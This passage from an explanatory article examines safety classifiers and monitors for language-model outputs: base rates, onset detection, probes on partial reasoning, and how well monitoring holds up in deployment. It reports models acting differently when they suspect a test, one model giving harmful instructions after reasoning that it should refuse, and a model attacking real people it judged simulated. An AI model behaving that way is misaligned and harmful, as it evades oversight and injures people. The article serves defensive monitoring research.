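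The classifier never halted only the safe response, which Lenin and colleagues take as a sign that it was judging the prompt. But a classifier that used only the prompt would always treat both responses alike, so the 13.9% suggests that this one got some information from the response. The timing of its alarms is stronger evidence that it relied on the prompt. On harmful responses, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

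The reason is that harm began at the first token in 97.8% of the unsafe training responses, so the classifier had little training on responses that became harmful later. Lenin and colleagues therefore created 106,043 further examples, with safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. Half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. They fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on these examples, then averaged the copy's weights with the original's. Across six benchmarks, false alarms fell from 23.0% to 14.3% of safe responses, and misses fell from 30.2% to 19.5% of unsafe ones.

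Averaging reduced the ability to catch harm that begins partway through an output. In an earlier round, the fine-tuned model alone had a recall of 72.6% on the onset test, compared with 47.6% for the average, but its benchmark F1 was lower, at 76.3 compared with the average's 81.0.

The paired test can be misleading too. In an early attempt, the safe and unsafe responses came from different language models. Accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but benchmark F1 rose by only 0.16 points. The classifier had probably learned to recognise the two models' writing styles.

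### When harm is rare

Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier halts 95% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens to a million outputs.

| | Halted | Not halted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful outputs | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless outputs | 1,000 | 998,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 halts, about 9%, are justified. Catching every harmful output would barely change that share, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. Even at 9%, the classifier is worth using if a missed harm is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because it prevents 95 harms and causes 1,000 false alarms.

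Benchmark precision is a poor guide to the share of halts that would be justified in ordinary traffic. HaloGuard's precision is 84.1% on its six benchmarks, where about half of the responses are unsafe. If its error rates stayed the same but only one output in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one in 1,700 halts would be justified. The false-alarm rate should be much lower on ordinary traffic, because benchmarks contain many borderline responses, but measuring how much lower requires real traffic.

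Screening in two stages makes the second classifier's task easier by raising the share of its inputs that are harmful. If Cunningham and colleagues' probe sends 5.5% of traffic, including nearly all of the harmful outputs, to the larger classifier, that share rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 550. The final system flags 0.05% of traffic, or 500 outputs in a million. If 95 of those were harmful, 19% of the halts would be justified.

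### Predicting an unsafe answer from partial reasoning

Prediction is most useful while the model is reasoning out of the user's sight, because halting then can prevent the harmful answer altogether. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be safe. The probe's input was the activations at the end of a sentence of reasoning.

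The activations were more informative than the text. On one benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 for identifying safe answers was 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning and 27 for random guesses that matched the actual proportion of safe answers. The text could be misleading. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the instructions.

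F1 rose roughly linearly, from about 50 before any reasoning to 75–80 after all of it. Since 50 is well above guessing, much of the signal comes from the request. Some requests get unsafe answers more often than others, just as some repair tasks fail more often. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's final stance may be largely settled early in its reasoning. To test this, we would need to sample several chains of reasoning for the same request and check whether the probe can predict which will end in an unsafe answer.

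All the requests were harmful, and up to 75% of the answers were unsafe, so the results show how well the probe predicts refusals but not how often it would interrupt ordinary conversations. A classifier trained on final answers may not be a good substitute for the probe. Lenin and colleagues did not train HaloGuard on reasoning. They note that a model may deliberate at length over a harmful request before declining it.

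### Whether test results hold in deployment

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that believes its actions are real. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools to look for such suspicion in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, we can't correct a monitor's estimates for the effect.

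A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test is a greater problem for prediction than for detection. Dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whatever the model suspected when it wrote them, so a classifier that recognises the text should still work. But a prediction also depends on what the model will do next. Suppose an agent goes on to cause harm from a certain prefix 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 12% of the time otherwise. Even a perfect predictor trained on tests the agent suspected would estimate the risk at 2%. If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should halt above a risk of about 9%, so it would wrongly let the agent continue when the real risk is 12%. Probes may also learn to recognise the model's suspicion instead of harm if most of their harmful training examples come from tests.

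A model can also suspect that a situation is simulated when it is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people outside its assigned test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. A monitor that treats such reasoning as a sign of a harmless exercise would miss the attack.

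The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release and tracks how easy they are to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. A detection rate measured on one generation of models may therefore be too high for the next.

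Real traffic can show how often a monitor halts outputs, but it is a poor way to measure how many harmful outputs the monitor misses. In the example with one harmful output in 10,000, the monitor misses five harmful outputs per million outputs. If it caught only 50% of them in deployment, it would miss 50 per million. Reviewers who read 10,000 random outputs that the monitor let through would expect to find 0.05 harmful ones in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so they would probably find none either way.
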